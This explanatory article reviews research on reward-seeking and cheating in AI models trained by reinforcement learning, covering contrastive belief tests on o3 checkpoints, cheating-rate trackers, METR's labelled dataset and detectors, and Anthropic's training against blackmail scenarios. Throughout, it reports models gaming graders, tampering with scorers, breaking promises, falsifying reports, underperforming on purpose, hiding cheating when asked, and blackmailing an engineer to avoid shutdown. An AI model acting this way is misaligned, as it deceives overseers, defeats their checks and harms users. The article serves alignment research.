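Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research studied models trained by *reinforcement learning*, in which an automated grader scores a model's attempts at tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scored well. They call a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards.

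To measure this, they give two copies of a model opposite beliefs. One test concerns two equally correct ways to build a list in the programming language Python, a loop and a one-line expression called a comprehension.

| | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|
| Belief about the grader | prefers comprehensions | prefers loops |
| Belief about users | prefer loops | prefer comprehensions |
| A model that serves the grader writes | comprehensions | loops |
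| A model that serves users writes | loops | comprehensions |
| A model that ignores both writes | its usual mix | its usual mix |

The measure is the share of comprehensions in copy A's code minus the share in copy B's. A positive value means the model follows the grader.

The beliefs come from further training on invented documents, such as news articles, company memos and academic papers, with about 4,600 documents for each side of a conflict. The documents describe what the grader or the users prefer but never how AI models behave, so a model whose code reflects the beliefs can't just be imitating what it has read. If the same claims were in the prompt instead, a model might not believe them, or might recognise a test and do what it thinks the testers want.

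An earlier version failed because it changed only one belief at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leaders read that European law required comprehensions, concluded that the leaders must want to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions. Similarly, a model whose goal is to help users might copy the grader's preference because it assumes users share it. Making the model believe that users and the grader have conflicting preferences removes this ambiguity.

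The researchers then checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with public weights. They had trained one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leaders. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right target each time. For the model trained to please the grader, the gap between grader and users was 81 percentage points. But on three other sets of tasks, the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the model's training, which had to overcome an existing lean towards the grader. The method is therefore less well tested for users than for the other two targets.

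### Four checkpoints of o3

The researchers applied the method to four *checkpoints*, copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different times during one training run, which was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training. The four authorities (the grader, users, OpenAI's leaders and, as a control, European law) form six pairs. The researchers retrained 36 copies of each checkpoint (6 pairs × 3 features of coding style × 2 directions) and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks.

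On average, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew in the grader's favour from the early to the late checkpoint. The gaps among those three changed comparatively little. The shift towards the grader was clear on short Python tasks and on a task about keeping promises, but weaker and sometimes uncertain on two other main sets.

They also tested whether the model keeps a promise, a more serious matter than coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then can't finish its coding assignment without it. One copy had read that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders want honesty, and the other had read the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 attempts.

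| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leaders want honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leaders want the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Percentage points are a poor measure when rates are close to 0 or 100%, so the researchers compared odds for coding style. Believing that the grader rewards finishing multiplied the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise by about 2, and the late checkpoint's by about 68. The 87% rate was close to the late checkpoint's rate before it read the documents, which suggests that it already behaved as if finishing the task was what counted. A second test, in which the model could avoid bad consequences by falsifying a report, showed a similar pattern.

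### Why this tests the button argument

In Yudkowsky's example, we can tell whether the AI learned "strawberry" or "something pressed the button" only from a case where the two differ. Højmark and colleagues create such a case without changing any rewards. It is as if people convinced the AI that the button is now pressed for scarves, while the person who asked for strawberries still wants strawberries. The AI would switch to scarves if it had learned "something pressed the button", but would keep fetching strawberries if it had learned "strawberry".

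The late checkpoint's behaviour changed as the button concept predicts, and the early checkpoint's changed much less. This is evidence that training moved the model towards the grader's approval, whereas the thought experiment could show only that this was possible. But the model had not learned approval alone. Even when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing, it kept its promise in 13% of attempts, though in some of these it may not have recalled the documents.

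Later checkpoints might have absorbed the documents better, or recalled them more often because they reasoned for longer, but either change would probably have widened the gaps between users and leaders too. The documents about the grader may also have been more convincing than the others, which could widen the gap at every checkpoint but would not explain why it grew.

As another check, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained, without their involvement, on coding tasks in a way that led the models to cheat. On the choice between loops and comprehensions, the average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 points in the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 in the version that cheated. In Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15. Redwood's impression was that gpt-oss-120b had learned to cheat more strongly than Kimi K2.5.

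The evidence about o3 comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the evidence doesn't describe the o3 that people used. The researchers had to revise the documents many times before the method worked, so if the method found no gap in a new model, they couldn't tell whether the model was free of reward-seeking or the documents had failed. More capable models might also detect the edits to their beliefs and hide their preferences.

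Several motives would produce the same gap. A model could want approval for its own sake or to protect some other aim. According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, motives close to reward-seeking, such as wanting to be deployed, are at least as plausible as reward-seeking itself. A model with any of these motives would follow the grader in this test, but the motives could lead to different behaviour when no grader is present.

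### How often agents cheat

The contrastive method requires retraining a model, which outsiders usually can't do with the leading models, but they can still count how often a finished model cheats. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary that the agent should respect.

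| Model | Share of runs with cheating, averaged over scenarios |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The tracker's front page gives the figures for Astra and Neon, and *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), from the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, gives the other three.

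Very different patterns of behaviour can produce the same average cheating rate. A model would score 8% if it cheated in 8% of runs in every scenario, but also if it always cheated in two of the 25 scenarios and never in the rest. The rate also doesn't show what goal the model was pursuing. In one run, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. It may have been pursuing a good score, or it may have learned "free up space" without the unstated condition that other people's work should survive. In the second case, it learned something that usually accompanies the intended goal, and it could have deleted the file without any reasoning about a grader.

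The rate of cheating also depends on the setting. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Vaid then changed only the label on the cheat. Nearly every agent copied a cheat labelled "accepted", but most also copied one labelled "rejected". This suggests that the agents were imitating their teammates as well as seeking approval, since a rejection should have deterred agents that cared only about approval.

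Counts of cheating miss some cases. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported on five models it had tested on cybersecurity tasks. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, gives rates from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, which attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs. Reading the models' written reasoning also failed to reveal every case. The institute cautioned that cheating does not imply a humanlike intention to deceive. NIST, the US standards agency, similarly warns that its own counts show what its current tool detected and are not a claim about how any model behaves.

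### How reviewers label real examples

Testing a cheating detector requires examples with reliable labels. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a collection of such examples called MALT. It contains 10,919 records of 21 models working as agents on 403 software and research tasks.

METR found natural examples of cheating by looking for suspiciously high or otherwise odd scores, searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", and having a model sort the records. People reviewed every example before it was added to the collection, which contains 103 unprompted cases of a model bypassing or ignoring the constraints of its task. METR also looked for models that deliberately underperform, but found no clear natural cases, so it instructed a model to do this. The model's reasoning often mentioned the instruction, so another model removed those mentions.

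| Records | Number |
|---|---|
| Reviewed, with one of the behaviours | 1,676 |
| Reviewed, harmless | 1,014 |
| Presumed harmless, not reviewed | 8,229 |

METR estimates that 6% of the unreviewed records, or about 490, have the wrong label. That is more than twice the number of natural examples of all kinds it had found. METR also says that the frequency of the labels is not a meaningful estimate of how often models behave this way, because the search favoured some tasks and people reviewed only some of the runs.

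The best detectors were language models with simple instructions. On the reviewed records, they reached an AUROC of 0.96 for cheating and 0.91 for underperformance. With false alarms on 5% of harmless runs, they caught 80% to 90% of the bad ones. Among 10,000 runs with 100 bad ones, that would mean 80 to 90 correct alarms and 495 false ones. These scores measure agreement with human reviewers, so a detector scores higher if it misses a cheat that reviewers mistakenly labelled harmless.

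METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* collects cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, and listed 44 at one point. It shows that this happens, but it can't be used to calculate how often without the number of uneventful runs, and it leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

### Whether more examples help, or different ones

After Anthropic found that its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down, it tried training on similar scenarios. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared several sets of training examples on three such dilemmas, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

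| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned choices on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| An AI advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million | about 1% |

The examples in the second and third rows show the same correct choice but differ in the reasons the AI gives, and those reasons accounted for most of the difference in results. A label on the action alone would have been the same for both sets, although the models learned different things from them.

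Training on cases like the test did not reduce misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's separate automated audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such cases, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not. The advice examples improved results on both the test and an older version of the audit, even though they contain only conversations, with no AI acting on its own. The quality of these examples also mattered. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate on the test was 19%.

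Training on documents about those values and stories about admirable AIs also helped, reducing the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19% in one experiment. In another, the researchers added descriptions of tools to training conversations that included harmful requests. The tools were of no use for the task, but adding the descriptions made the model improve faster on the dilemmas.

These results are evidence against the model having learned the narrowest concept that fits the first kind of training, something like "refuse when the scene looks like this". They are less useful for distinguishing good values from a goal of satisfying assessors, because a model that had learned what Anthropic's assessors look for could also do well in an unfamiliar audit. Applying the contrastive method before and after the advice training would test this distinction more directly.

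### Varied training and the grader

Kutasov and colleagues conclude that variety in safety training helps it carry over to new situations. Højmark and colleagues point out, however, that in reinforcement learning, following the grader's preferences is a general strategy that scores well in many environments, and they expect models to rely on it more with more training of this kind. If so, adding more kinds of task could also favour reward-seeking over narrower habits, even with the same amount of computation.

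A simple count shows why this might happen. Suppose a training run has 10,000 attempts, split evenly among the kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind is useful in 1,000 attempts if there are ten kinds, but in only ten attempts if there are 1,000 kinds. Working out what the grader rewards and doing it is useful in all 10,000 attempts either way, so variety helps this strategy relative to the narrow tricks.

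"Do what the developers intend" is as general a strategy as seeking approval. If the grader always rewarded what the developers intended, variety would favour both strategies equally over the tricks. But if the grader rewarded the wrong thing in 1% of attempts, seeking approval would score better in those attempts and no worse in the others, so the grader's mistakes have the same effect as the watcher's slip on the banana peel.

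These counts are only an illustration. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Apollo Research with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, presents a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures that make a trait more common. The framework could help test such arguments on real training runs.

This concern is consistent with Anthropic's results for the advice examples and the documents. Both teach by imitation, without a grader, and people can choose them to show good reasons. In reinforcement learning, the model finds its own way to a high score. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that encourage it.

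Højmark and colleagues suggest repeating their measurement during training in such environments. If a model sides with the grader much more than before, the grader may be rewarding something its developers did not intend. They have not yet tested whether this works as a warning.
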